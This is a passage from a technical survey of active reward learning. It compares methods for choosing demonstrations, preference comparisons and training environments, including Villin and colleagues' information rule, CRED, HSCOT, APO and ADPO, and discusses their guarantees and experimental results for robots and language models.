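Villin and colleagues call g(e) the information gain of e, but it is a ratio, not the expected fall in uncertainty that the name usually means. It is large if behaviour in e depends heavily on some direction the system knows little about. They prove that, once the estimate of θ is good enough, the regret in e is, up to a constant factor, at most g(e) times a quantity that is the same for every environment. The environment with the largest g(e) therefore has the weakest guarantee, and the system asks for the next demonstration there. So this rule also uses one environment as both query and target, but it has a different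 measure of which environment is worst.

### Why duplicates don't matter

Suppose the system has n₁ demonstrations from environment 1 and n₂ from environment 2. The first group gives information only about B and the second only about C, so the gains are 1/n₁ and 1/n₂. The rule therefore alternates between the two environments.

If we add eight exact copies of environment 1, there are ten environments in total. A round-robin schedule, which visits each environment in turn, would use 90 of its first 100 demonstrations to learn about B and only ten to learn about C. Under the information rule, a demonstration in environment 1 or any of its copies lowers the gain of all nine, so about 50 demonstrations go to each question. The largest gain ends up at about 1/50, compared with 1/10 for round-robin. Duplicates don't affect the regret rule either, because once the system has learned what to do in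 environment 1, it has no regret in the copies.

Unlike the regret rule, the information rule would alternate between B and C even if C were worth ±3,000. This makes sense when the estimates are already close, because a person with a strong preference leaves little doubt about what to choose. It makes less sense at the start, when the system can't yet tell whether C is good or bad and has much more to lose from a wrong guess about C than about B.

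The main theorem generalises the example with ten environments. After n demonstrations, the regret in every available environment is, with high probability, at most of the order of

> d\* · d_U / n,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the dimension of the joint identifiable subspace, which contains every direction that at least one of the environments can reveal. The other factor, d\*, measures how noisy the person's runs are compared with the information they carry. The number of environments does not appear. For round-robin, the same analysis gives a bound of order d\* times the number of environments, divided by n. In the example, d_U is 2 and there are ten environments, so the information rule improves the bound by a factor of five.

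The proof resembles the ellipsoid argument for repeated IRL. Each demonstration with a gain of g multiplies the determinant of H_k, a measure of volume, by at least 1 + g. But the determinant can grow only roughly as fast as k to the power d_U, so large gains become rare. Because the rule always selects the environment with the largest gain, when that gain is small, the gain from every other environment is small too.

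Besides this guarantee for the available environments, there is a further bound for unseen ones, which includes an error that remains however many demonstrations are collected.

### The warm-up

The curvature depends on the true weights, which the system doesn't know, so it uses its current estimate. If the estimate is badly wrong, the gains are wrong too. Villin and colleagues therefore split the method into two phases. In the warm-up, the system takes demonstrations from the environments in turn until it has enough information in every identifiable direction. In each round of the active phase, it recalculates the curvature matrices, requests a demonstration from the environment with the largest gain, and refits the weights.

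Nobody can calculate exactly how long a warm-up the theorem requires, because that depends on the true weights, but the formulas set a minimum. The information required grows with the fourth power of the run length. For the main experiments, with runs of 100 steps and a temperature of 0.05, the warm-up would have to last at least tens of millions of rounds. The experiments had only 100 rounds, with the first third as warm-up, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Villin and colleagues acknowledge that the required warm-up is conservative and treat its length as a setting to tune.

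Similarly, the information rule has a better bound than round-robin only if there are more environments than identifiable directions. The first experiments had ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. By the earlier count, a single environment of this size can reveal about 80 directions, so round-robin would have the better bound. If the information rule does better in these experiments, the theorem doesn't explain why.

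### Ten environments or a hundred mazes

In those experiments, Villin and colleagues compared four kinds of training set. They built each kind by adjusting the dynamics until the angles between the environments' shaping directions were close to a target. The system saw one demonstration per round. They measured the largest regret, including the bonus for randomness, in any of the ten environments and averaged the results over 20 runs.

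| Training set | What happened |
|---|---|
| Equivalent: every environment reveals the same things | All methods did about equally well |
| Similar: rewards transfer well between all pairs | Methods that saw only one environment started to fall behind |
| Uniformly diverse: rewards transfer equally poorly between all pairs | The information rule chose environments almost exactly as round-robin did |
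| Arbitrarily diverse: some pairs transfer much better than others | The information rule had its largest advantage |

In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the rule mostly chose environments that resembled many others, where a demonstration was useful for several environments at once. It also often chose the most isolated environment, where a demonstration provided information that the others could not. Round-robin chose every environment equally often and ended with about three times as much regret as the information rule without a warm-up.

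The "uniformly diverse" sets were less diverse than the name suggests. The procedure was meant to produce a second principal angle of 45 degrees between environments, but the average was only about 2 degrees, compared with about 33 degrees in the arbitrarily diverse sets. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether active choice helps when all the environments are very different from one another.

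The warm-up was unnecessary. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, regret increased steadily with the share of rounds spent on it. Spending a third of the rounds on warm-up raised the final regret by about 15 per cent compared with no warm-up, and spending half raised it by up to 30 per cent. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may cover all the directions early on without a warm-up, because it favours the most uncertain ones.

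The second test used sets of 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid. The expert received a reward for waiting in any of three goal cells. The mazes ranged from almost empty to very cramped, and in about a third of them, walls cut off all three goals. Without a warm-up, the information rule needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that round-robin reached with 100. The version with a warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without one.

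Round-robin is a weak baseline here because, with 100 mazes and 100 demonstrations, it visits each maze exactly once and can't return to the useful ones. But the information rule also beat round-robin with five and 20 mazes, and it beat the regret rule at all three sizes. Two of the researchers had helped develop the regret rule, so a careless implementation of it seems less likely than usual. Still, all of this evidence comes from one paper and small simulated worlds.

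The information rule also takes less computation. To choose the next environment in round k, the regret rule needs on the order of k plans for each available environment, or about 5,000 plans in round 50 with 100 mazes. The information rule reuses policies the system already computed while fitting the reward function. But the experiments with it are limited to small environments with known dynamics, whereas ED-AIRL needs only a simulator.

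If going back to the person after every round is impractical, the system can choose all the environments in advance, with every weight set to zero. This version did reasonably well in the arbitrarily diverse sets but worse than round-robin in the mazes. The person's demonstrations in the first few mazes evidently matter for choosing the later ones.

### What a maze without a reachable goal reveals

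The two papers disagree about mazes where the person cannot reach a goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that such mazes yield "no information at all" and cite this as a drawback of choosing mazes at random. In the experiments by Villin and colleagues, the information rule often selected these mazes.

The explanation lies in what each paper assumes about how a person acts when they have nothing to gain. If we assume only that an expert takes a best action, then when all actions are equally good they might do anything, even walk in circles, and we can't infer their preferences from it. For the same reason, Amin and Singh excluded people who are indifferent to everything.

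By contrast, an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness chooses all actions equally often when they are equally good, so the system can recognise indifference. If the expert wanders evenly through an open maze, none of the cells they can reach is worth more than the others, so the goals must be somewhere else. At a temperature of 0.05, an advantage of 0.1 for one of two actions would make the expert choose it about 88 per cent of the time, so wandering evenly is strong evidence that the actions' values are close.

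This also helps explain why the information rule tends to select such mazes. Curvature is highest when the expert is undecided, and in an open maze with no reachable goal, the expert chooses between equally good actions at every step. In a maze with a nearby goal, the expert walks to it and waits there for most of the 100 steps, repeating the same choice.

By this reasoning, the remark by Kleine Buening and colleagues is too strong even for their own experiments. They also model the expert's choices as random, with equal probabilities for equally good actions, so wandering would be informative in their mazes as well. The remark is true if the walls leave the person nowhere to go. The regret rule also doesn't necessarily avoid mazes without a reachable goal, because the system isn't told in advance where the goals are. If it assigns some probability to a goal being among the cells the person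 can reach, it will predict regret there and may request a demonstration.

For a real person, the earlier assumption may be closer to the truth. Someone who realises that they can't reach a goal will probably stop rather than keep choosing at random among four moves and waiting. Under the model used by Villin and colleagues, an indifferent expert would wait ten steps in a row only about once in ten million times, so the system would conclude that the person values waiting in that cell. The expert also waits at a goal, so the system would mistake the place where the person gave up for the place they wanted to reach.

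## What changes when the questions are comparisons?

When a person gives a demonstration, the system chooses the environment and the person decides what to do in it. With a comparison, the system also chooses the two behaviours, and the person only says which is better. The system has more control over what each question is about, but it learns much less from each answer.

### What one answer rules out

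Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route over 10 metres of grass and 20 metres of gravel, or a longer one over 40 metres of gravel. If the person prefers the short route, a metre of grass bothers them at most twice as much as a metre of gravel. In the earlier notation, the answer gives one inequality, w · d ≥ 0, where d is the difference between the two routes' feature totals. The system can discard every set of weights that violates it.

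The answer gives no information about brick, because neither route includes any. To learn about brick, the system needs an environment whose routes differ in how much brick they cross. The running example has the same limit. Question 1 amounts to comparing A with B, and question 2 to comparing A with C, so environment 1 lacks the behaviours needed to ask question 2. The earlier theorem by Larian and colleagues implies that even unlimited comparisons in one environment can leave errors that matter in another.

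People also answer inconsistently, especially when the two behaviours are close in value, so the system lowers the probability of weights that conflict with an answer instead of discarding them.

Within a single environment, comparisons can reveal preferences that demonstrations cannot. In the earlier home and office example, no number of demonstrations could show how A compared with C, but the system can ask whether the person would rather have a day at home with A or a day at the office with C.

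### Many comparisons or a few demonstrations

Larian and colleagues prove that with unlimited, error-free answers, comparisons narrow down the reward function more than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. The other three are restricted kinds of comparison. A demonstration shows that the best run beats every other run from the same starting state. A correction compares two runs from the same starting state, and an emergency stop compares halting with continuing the same run. The full set of comparisons includes all of these, so it must constrain the reward function at least as much. To prove it constrains the reward function more, Larian and colleagues assume at least one comparison has an answer that the other kind of feedback doesn't already imply.

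Some of the extra information that comparisons provide over demonstrations is about behaviours nobody would choose. Suppose an environment offers A, B and C, worth 3, 2 and 1. A demonstration shows that A is best, and a comparison can add that B is better than C. This is useless where A is available, but it determines the right choice in a target environment that offers only B and C. How useful the extra information is therefore depends on the target set.

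Larian and colleagues drew random queries in one small grid world with two features and measured what share of all possible weights still fitted the answers. They tried eight budgets, from one query to 20, with 100 repeats of each. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every budget. Comparisons came close only after 15 to 20 queries, while corrections and emergency stops levelled off much earlier. Even one demonstration left only a narrow range of weights, because it implies that each action taken was at least as good as every alternative. Ten steps with four available actions at each step give 30 inequalities, although many may be redundant.

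Larian and colleagues write that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but this never happens in their measurements. It is a prediction from the theory for unlimited data. The test also counts a whole demonstration and a single choice between two runs as one query each, though a demonstration normally takes more of the person's time.

Random selection probably puts comparisons at a particular disadvantage, because random pairs of behaviours often don't differ in any important way. With two features, and ignoring the overall scale of the weights, the only unknown is an angle. A well-chosen comparison could halve the range of possible angles, so ten could reduce it about a thousandfold if the environment offered suitable pairs.

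### Asking about the costliest confusion

Information gain is the standard way to choose pairs, but, as described at the start, it gives credit for learning facts that would not change behaviour. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) show how common such facts can be. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car and planned the best path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths fell into a few clusters, since many different weights led to nearly the same driving.

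Their rule therefore compares paths. The system samples weights from its belief and plans the best path for each sample. For every pair of samples, it works out how badly the first path would do if the second set of weights were correct, and vice versa. It adds the two figures, multiplies the sum by the probability of both samples, and shows the person the pair of paths with the highest result. Wilde and colleagues measure regret as a ratio of costs instead of a difference, but the principle is the same.

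In simulations, this rule learned good behaviour from fewer questions than a leading alternative. The questions were also easier to answer, because two paths usually look quite different to the person when mistaking one for the other would have bad consequences.

The rule takes behaviour into account, but it measures how bad it would be to confuse two candidates, whereas the policy-aware score measures how much the answer should improve the policy. Wilde and colleagues define the rule for one environment and one starting state, and use other scenarios only for testing. Any measure based on behaviour requires a choice of scenarios. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) makes this point about a similar measure, the reward collected with the learned weights relative to the true ones, which it calls "not global" because it applies only to the scenarios for which someone has computed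 the behaviour.

### Agreement about the target's behaviours

The maximum-regret rule also requires a plan for every sampled reward function, which may take too long for a complicated robot. Ellis and colleagues avoid planning by asking how well the remaining reward functions would agree about a fixed list of behaviours in the target environment. Let R and R′ be two independent draws from the current belief, and let f(R, R′) measure their agreement. The score is

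> score(q) = Σ E[P(a|q, R) · P(a|q, R′) · f(R, R′)] / P(a), summed over the possible answers a,

where E is the average over the two draws. A pair of reward functions counts for more if both make the answer likely. The result is the agreement that the system expects between two draws from its belief after it hears the answer.

To use the formula, the system samples reward functions from its belief and computes f for every pair. It then calculates the probability of each answer to each candidate question under each sample, and picks the question with the highest score. The query environment affects only the answers and the target environment affects only f, so the system can compute f once per round and reuse it for all the questions.

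Ellis and colleagues test three versions of f. One compares how two reward functions rank a set of target behaviours. Another uses the EPIC distance from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which compares reward functions without training a policy. A low EPIC distance from the true reward function predicts low regret, so this version is indirectly linked to performance.

The third version uses log-likelihood and is more closely linked to regret. It takes a list of comparisons in the target environment and measures how likely a person with reward function R would be to give the answers that R′ implies, and vice versa. Under the usual model of noisy choice with a temperature of 1, the log-probability of choosing the worse of two options is lower than that of choosing the better by exactly the difference in their values. A disagreement between R and R′ therefore lowers f in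 proportion to the reward at stake.

In the running example, suppose the target is environment 2 and the list contains that environment's only choice, between A and C. Question 2 then raises the expected agreement by 3, and question 1 doesn't change it. If the target is environment 1, question 1 raises the expected agreement by 1. These figures are twice the policy-aware scores of 1.5 and 0.5, because f counts each disagreement from both sides.

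The match is this close because each environment offers only two options. A planning robot will choose the best of all the behaviours available to it, whereas the list may include many pairs it would never consider. The score then rewards learning which of two bad behaviours is worse. Ellis and colleagues advise using a list that represents the environment where the system will be used. A designer with several target environments could include behaviours from each in proportion to its weight, but the published experiments use one target at a time.

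All three versions beat information gain in the feeding-arm experiment described earlier. The reward in that experiment fell as the end of the arm got farther from the spoon's goal position, which the system did not know. Ellis and colleagues sampled 20 goal positions and repeated the experiment 100 times.

Two further experiments used only the ranking and log-likelihood versions. In the first, the source and target domains shared 15 artificial features, but ten of them had a different distribution in the target. In the second, the questions were about comments from a veterinary forum on Reddit, and the target was a philosophy forum. The simulated users weighed features such as readability and sentiment. Both versions beat information gain in both experiments. On the forum data, the log-likelihood version even beat the ranking version on the ranking version's own measure, possibly because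 the system looks only one question ahead.

These experiments are good evidence that questions should be chosen with the target in mind. They don't measure how much reward a robot would lose by planning with what it has learned, so the benefit to its behaviour remains unknown.

### Designing an environment for the comparison

These methods fix the environment in which the person answers. CRED (counterfactual reasoning and environment design) chooses the environment together with the two behaviours. It applies the idea behind ED-BIRL to comparisons but ranks them by information gain instead of regret. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) introduced the method, and *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a revised version on more tasks and with people.

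To pick a question, the system goes through these steps:

1. It proposes an environment, for example a street map with particular surfaces on each road.
2. It samples many sets of weights from its belief and keeps a few that differ widely.
3. It plans the best behaviour in that environment for each set, as if those weights were the person's.
4. It calculates the information gain for every pair of these behaviours and records the highest.
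5. It uses the results so far to propose a more promising environment, and repeats the process.

The person then sees the best pair found across all the environments. The search in the last step uses Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems where each trial takes a lot of computation. If the system tries 20 environments with ten sets of weights in each, one question requires 200 plans. Tung and colleagues name this amount of computation as a limitation.

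CRED does not use a target set. In the running example, with a temperature of 1, comparing A with C yields about 0.72 bits of information and comparing A with B yields about 0.16, because people answer more reliably when more is at stake. CRED would therefore ask about C first, even for a system that would act only in environment 1.

The 2025 experiments nevertheless measured performance in held-out environments. In the first task, a robot crossed brick, gravel, sand and grass in a grid world. The researchers used one map for training and three others for testing. In the second task, the system learned from an artificial network of nine junctions and then planned routes on a real street map, where distances and travel times could be far longer. Ten simulated users had different preferences.

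The two baselines could not change the training environment. One picked the most informative pair from a set of random runs. The other planned with the average weights under the current belief and acted at random a quarter of the time. The researchers also tested each half of CRED separately. The table shows the average reward lost in the test environments, as a percentage of what the best policy would earn.

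| Method | Grid world | Street map |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Random runs | 4.43 | 0.33 |
| Average weights | 6.32 | 0.62 |
| Average weights, with environment design | 4.77 | 3.49 |
| Sampled weights, without environment design | 4.54 | 1.72 |

CRED's advantage over all the other methods was statistically significant in the grid world but not on the street map. Neither half of the method beat random runs on its own. Designing an environment doesn't help much if the system can't find two behaviours there that reveal the person's preferences.

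The table doesn't show whether designed environments are better than random ones, because every method without environment design stayed in one training environment. Tung and colleagues tested this in 2026 by giving other methods as many randomly chosen environments as CRED examined. The tasks were landing a spacecraft in wind, carrying coffee across a cluttered table and delivering food over different surfaces. CRED learned more accurate rewards than almost all the alternatives. The exception was random runs in random environments, which were competitive on the delivery task. Those runs did not have to reach the goal, which made them more varied but harder for people to interpret.

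The 2026 version measures accuracy as the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. CRED reached 0.998 for the spacecraft, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for the deliveries. A high correlation doesn't guarantee low regret, since a small error can matter a lot when two options are close or when an environment makes one feature decisive. The 2025 experiments measured held-out regret but had no random-environment baseline, while the 2026 experiments included that baseline but did not measure held-out regret.

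In a study in the 2026 paper, 25 people answered six questions per method in each of two tasks. With CRED, the median correlation was 0.97 for the table and 0.78 for the deliveries, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for random runs in random environments. The difference for the table was not statistically significant. Participants found CRED's questions easier and less tiring. To check the learned weights, the researchers had told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. The study therefore shows that people can answer such questions consistently, but not how well the method would recover their own preferences.

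### What a teacher who knows the reward can do

Larian and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), instead assumes a teacher who already knows the person's weights and wants to convey them in as few environments and questions as possible. It extends an algorithm that *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) introduced for demonstrations in one environment.

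The teacher first lists every distinct inequality that any available query could produce in any training environment. It then repeatedly selects the environment that can produce the most inequalities not yet covered, until the selected environments cover the whole list. Within these environments, it selects queries in the same way.

Suppose environments 1 and 2 are available, along with a new one that offers A, B and C together. The new environment allows comparisons between all three pairs, so HSCOT selects it first and needs no other. HSCOT counts all inequalities equally, however much reward depends on them. An environment with ten nearly identical teas allows 45 comparisons, so HSCOT would select it before any of these. The order wouldn't matter to a teacher who could finish the list, but one who ran out of time might have covered only the teas.

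HSCOT thus scores information about the reward function. It still has a kind of target set, because its stated aim is low average regret across the training environments. Larian and colleagues use these environments as a stand-in for unseen ones, assuming that both come from the same distribution.

The experiments tested HSCOT on six-by-six grid worlds and on mazes with lava. Each used 50 generated environments with the same true weights, held out ten for testing, and was repeated with ten random seeds. The baseline, random teaching, drew the same number of queries at random across the environments. With every type of feedback, HSCOT had zero held-out regret in the grid worlds and close to zero in the lava mazes, while random teaching left some regret throughout.

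The two approaches used similar numbers of environments:

| Feedback | Grid worlds: HSCOT | Grid worlds: random | Lava mazes: HSCOT | Lava mazes: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

With comparisons, HSCOT used only about one environment fewer in the grid worlds and fewer still in the lava mazes, so the gap in regret must come mainly from which environments and questions it selected. In the lava mazes, for example, two random runs seldom differed in whether they touched lava, so many of the random comparisons gave no information about the most important feature. Random emergency stops did better because they tended to happen just before the robot entered the lava.

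A learner that doesn't know the weights could not run HSCOT, because the teacher uses them to work out every answer in advance. Suppose an outcome is worth 0.3 and the learner knows only that its value lies between −1 and 1. The teacher can convey the value with two comparisons, showing that it is better than a sure 0.29 and worse than a sure 0.31. A learner that halves the range each time needs seven comparisons to get as close. HSCOT's results therefore show what good selection could achieve, but an actual learner would need more questions.

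How many more is unclear. Brown and Niekum used their own teacher as a benchmark for active learners that request demonstrations in a single environment. In 100 random grid worlds, one learner came close to the teacher by requesting demonstrations in the state where it might plausibly lose the most. Larian and colleagues did not run such a test for comparisons across several environments.

### The score that is still missing

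The methods differ in what they score and in where the agent's later performance counts.

| Method | What raises a comparison's score | Where performance counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wilde and colleagues | Regret from confusing two candidate paths | The query environment |
| Ellis and colleagues | Agreement between possible reward functions | One named target environment |
| CRED | Information about the weights | Not specified |
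| HSCOT | Inequalities not yet covered | The training environments |

None of them scores comparisons by how much the answers should improve the policy across an explicit target set, and no published study appears to do so. Lindner and colleagues' IDRL comes close in one respect because it can choose comparisons that help decide between candidate policies, but they tested it in one environment at a time.

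The weighted average from the section on several environments applies to any query, including comparisons. A comparison has only two possible answers, so it is much easier to score than a demonstration. In the earlier example with 20 target environments and 500 candidate comparisons, computing the exact score took 20,000 plans per round. A system could first use Ellis and colleagues' formula to pick the ten most promising comparisons and then compute the exact score only for those, which would take 400 plans.

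## How does the problem look when the environments are prompts to a language model?

When a language model answers questions, each prompt is a new environment. The prompt is the context, each possible response is an action, and the reward is a number measuring how well the response answers the prompt. The target set is the distribution of prompts that users will send. Environments 1 and 2 in the running example could be two prompts with two possible responses each, weighted by how often each prompt comes up.

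In the usual query, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to many of these comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

When the task ends after one response, the model has no later steps to plan for and never has to choose between a good answer about tax and a good poem. The ambiguity in the home and office example is therefore harmless here.

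The ambiguity matters again for agents that use tools, because running a command or editing a file changes what the agent reads next. An agent choosing between asking the user a question and starting work immediately has to know which resulting situation the user would prefer. The methods described here for choosing prompts deal only with single responses.

A language model can respond differently to each prompt, much like a system that replans. But the same weights produce every response, so training on one kind of prompt also changes the model's responses to others, sometimes for the worse. A system that samples several responses and shows the one its reward model ranks highest avoids this problem because it chooses separately for each prompt.

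### How Active Preference Optimization picks a question

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proposes APO, which chooses both the prompt and the two responses. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the numbers in a language model's last internal layer, with unknown weights θ. For two responses a and a′ to a prompt x, let z be the features of a minus those of a′. The person prefers a with probability σ(z · θ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

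APO keeps track of what it has learned in a matrix,

> H = λI + Σ σ′(z · θ̂) z zᵀ, summed over the comparisons so far,

where λ is a small constant, I is the identity matrix, σ′ is the slope of σ and θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights. This is the same kind of curvature matrix that Villin and colleagues use for demonstrations. The uncertainty about a pair of responses is

> b(x, a, a′) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

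which is large if the responses differ in a way that earlier comparisons did not cover. For each prompt, APO finds the pair with the largest b, then asks about the prompt whose pair has the largest b of all. *ActiveDPO* (2025) applies a similar rule to neural networks, with gradients in place of fixed features.

The guarantee bounds the largest regret on any prompt in the set. With high probability, this regret after T answers is at most on the order of d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of θ. Here d is the number of features, and κ is large if people's answers to some comparisons are almost certain in advance.

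The guarantee is for the worst prompt because of how APO selects questions. The regret on a prompt is at most the relevant uncertainty b times the error in the estimated weights. APO always asks where the uncertainty is largest, which reduces it everywhere, as in Villin and colleagues' proof. The argument does not depend on how often users send each prompt, so APO, like the worst-case rules for other environments, can ask about prompts that hardly anyone will send.

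The uncertainty b also does not depend on which response already looks better. Suppose the reward difference is almost certainly between 1 and 5 for one pair, and between −0.5 and 0.5 for another. APO selects the first pair because its range is wider, although the better response is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026) criticize this in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* and instead select pairs whose range includes zero. They report that their method needs fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic data.

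Their rule is closer to a policy-aware score, but it is designed to get every pair in the pool right, even when a mistake would barely reduce the reward. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes roughly a hundred times as many answers as detecting a difference of 0.1, and prevents a loss of at most 0.01 in reward.

### One unusual prompt among thousands

Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a large regret on one of them. In their example, each of N prompts has two responses. The feature difference z between the first response and the second is (1, 0) for the N − 1 ordinary prompts and (−½, √3/2) for the one unusual prompt. The true weights are α(½, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 on every prompt.

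If the number of questions T is much smaller than N, a random sample will probably miss the unusual prompt. The proof sets α to 2 ln(N − 1), which makes the person prefer the first response with probability 1 − 1/N. If all T answers favour the first response, the best-fitting weights, limited to the same length as the true ones, are (α, 0). These weights give the right choice on every ordinary prompt, but on the unusual one they make the first response look worse by α/2. This happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N.

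With 10,000 prompts and 500 questions, choosing prompts at random therefore fails at least 90 per cent of the time, and its regret on the unusual prompt is then about 9.2. APO's rule would ask about that prompt by its second question, because asking about one ordinary prompt reduces the uncertainty about all the others like it. If both answers favour the first response, the best-fitting weights then equal the true weights.

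However, the theorem measures regret only on the worst prompt. If users send all 10,000 prompts equally often, the average regret under random choice is less than 0.001, which many developers would accept. APO's rule works in this example, but its guarantee is too weak to show that. Preferences this strong make κ about N², or 100 million, so with 500 questions √(κ/T) alone is about 450.

### What the experiments measured

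Das and colleagues first tested APO on film reviews, with GPT-2 as the language model and a sentiment classifier giving the preferences in place of a person. From a pool of 5,000 comparisons, APO learned a more accurate reward model with 5 per cent of the labels than random choice did with 40 per cent. A language model trained with APO's reward model from 10 per cent of the labels won 60 per cent of the time against one trained with the best reward model from random choice.

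The second test used a dialogue dataset and a 2-billion-parameter model, with another reward model standing in for the person. APO again learned a more accurate reward model and won 60 per cent of the time. But the researchers had built the training pool to contain more close calls than the data they drew from, about 56 per cent compared with 43 per cent. They acknowledge that random choice is more likely to do badly in such a pool.

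In both tests, APO only chose among existing pairs of responses. The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, and the results are averages. These results suggest that APO can save labels, but they don't test its guarantee for the worst prompt.

A later comparison, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found much less benefit from active choice. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its active rule, which differs from APO, selected the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The study tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, with other models as judges.

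Active choice gave no consistent gain in win rate and made each round take about 20 times as long. It did help one model, Gemma-2B, on the harmlessness task with one of the judges. There, the model lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general benchmarks under random choice, with large differences between runs, but almost nothing under active choice.

Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own responses are already informative enough for random choice to work well. Random choice also gives each kind of prompt the same share of questions as it has in the pool, so if the test prompts have the same mix, the questions match the target distribution without anyone having to specify it.

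### Taking prompts as they come

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024), the system receives a prompt from a fixed distribution in each round instead of choosing one. It then picks two responses and asks the person to compare them only if its uncertainty, measured much as in APO, is above a threshold. Regret is summed over the prompts that arrive, so a common prompt counts more than a rare one.

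In the example with 10,000 prompts, this system would have only about a 5 per cent chance of encountering the unusual prompt in 500 rounds. It wouldn't look for that prompt, but would probably ask about it if it came up.

However many prompts arrive, the total regret is at most on the order of d²/Δ and the number of questions at most on the order of d²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between the best response to a prompt and any worse one. A near tie on a single rare prompt therefore weakens both guarantees. The target is the distribution the prompts come from. If they come from paid testers, the testers' interests determine what the system asks about, even if the public will use the system for something else.

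The practical version, ADPO, collects a label when the model predicts a small difference in reward between two responses. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction as if it were the person's answer. Ji and colleagues compared ADPO with ordinary DPO on about 62,000 prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter model. They varied the threshold for a small difference, which changed how many labels ADPO collected.

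| Benchmark | Before training | DPO, 62,000 labels | ADPO, 32,000 labels | ADPO, 16,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 58.3 | 60.6 | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 40.4 | 41.9 | 45.5 | 48.4 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 76.4 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8k (mathematics) | 27.9 | 29.7 | 28.5 | 20.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.7 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 83.4 |
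| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.1 | 60.2 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Average | 57.3 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 58.1 |

With 32,000 labels, ADPO had a slightly higher average than DPO, but only because of TruthfulQA. Across the other five benchmarks, DPO averaged 62.0 and ADPO 61.7. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on how much weight each kind of prompt gets.

The results also show why sharing one model matters. With 16,000 labels, training raised the TruthfulQA score by 8 points and lowered the mathematics score by 7.5. Ji and colleagues suggest that overfitting and unstable training may explain the weaker results.

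### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts

How much the choice of prompts matters also depends on how accurate a reward model is on prompts unlike those in its training data. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) separates preference data into the distributions of prompts, responses to each prompt, and preferences between those responses. The target set describes only the distribution of prompts, but the distributions of responses and preferences can also change.

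The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that a reward model ranked 72.3 per cent of familiar pairs correctly. Translating the prompts into other languages reduced this to 70.3 per cent, and replacing some words in the responses with random ones reduced it to 65.7 per cent. A translated prompt still contains the same question, so the small drop from translation is weak evidence of how well the model would do on new subjects.

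In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a general collection of comparisons, and tested them on mathematics and code. Explicit reward models have a separate output for the score, while implicit ones calculate it from the probability that the language model gives to a response, as in DPO. Across six language models, the explicit type was usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but the implicit type did as well or better on mathematics and code. A developer who compared the two types only on prompts like those in training could therefore choose the wrong one for the target prompts.

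A prompt can also change which response is best. *RMGAP* (2026) pairs each of four responses with a prompt written to suit it. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. Three Skywork reward models ranked between 64.7 and 70.0 per cent of pairs correctly on average, where guessing would give 50 per cent, but this accuracy does not measure regret.

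### Choosing questions for a stated target

The most direct test of choosing comparisons for a stated target comes from medicine. Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, want to learn how clinicians weigh the symptoms of Parkinson's disease against the side effects of treatment. Each question briefly describes a patient and gives two possible outcomes, much like a prompt with two responses. The designer also supplies the distribution of patients who will receive treatment.

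For each patient, the system estimates the probability that a clinician would prefer the outcome under one drug to that under another. It recommends the first drug if this probability is above one half. A question's score is the information its answer would give about that probability, averaged over the target patients. This is close to a policy-aware score, but it still counts information that moves a probability from 0.8 to 0.9, which doesn't change the recommendation.

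The experiments used 13 outcomes and a simulated clinician. When the drugs had moderately different effects, regret after 80 comparisons was 0.012, about a quarter of the regret under information gain about the clinician's preferences as a whole and about a third of the regret under EPIG, a rule aimed at predicting individual answers. EPIG used the same target patients, so that difference comes from what each rule measures. When the drugs had nearly the same effects, all three rules estimated the probabilities about equally well.

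Giordani and colleagues warn that the learned preferences may be less accurate for groups that are rare in the target population. The main experiments drew patients for choosing questions and for testing from the same population, so the results don't show how serious this problem would be.

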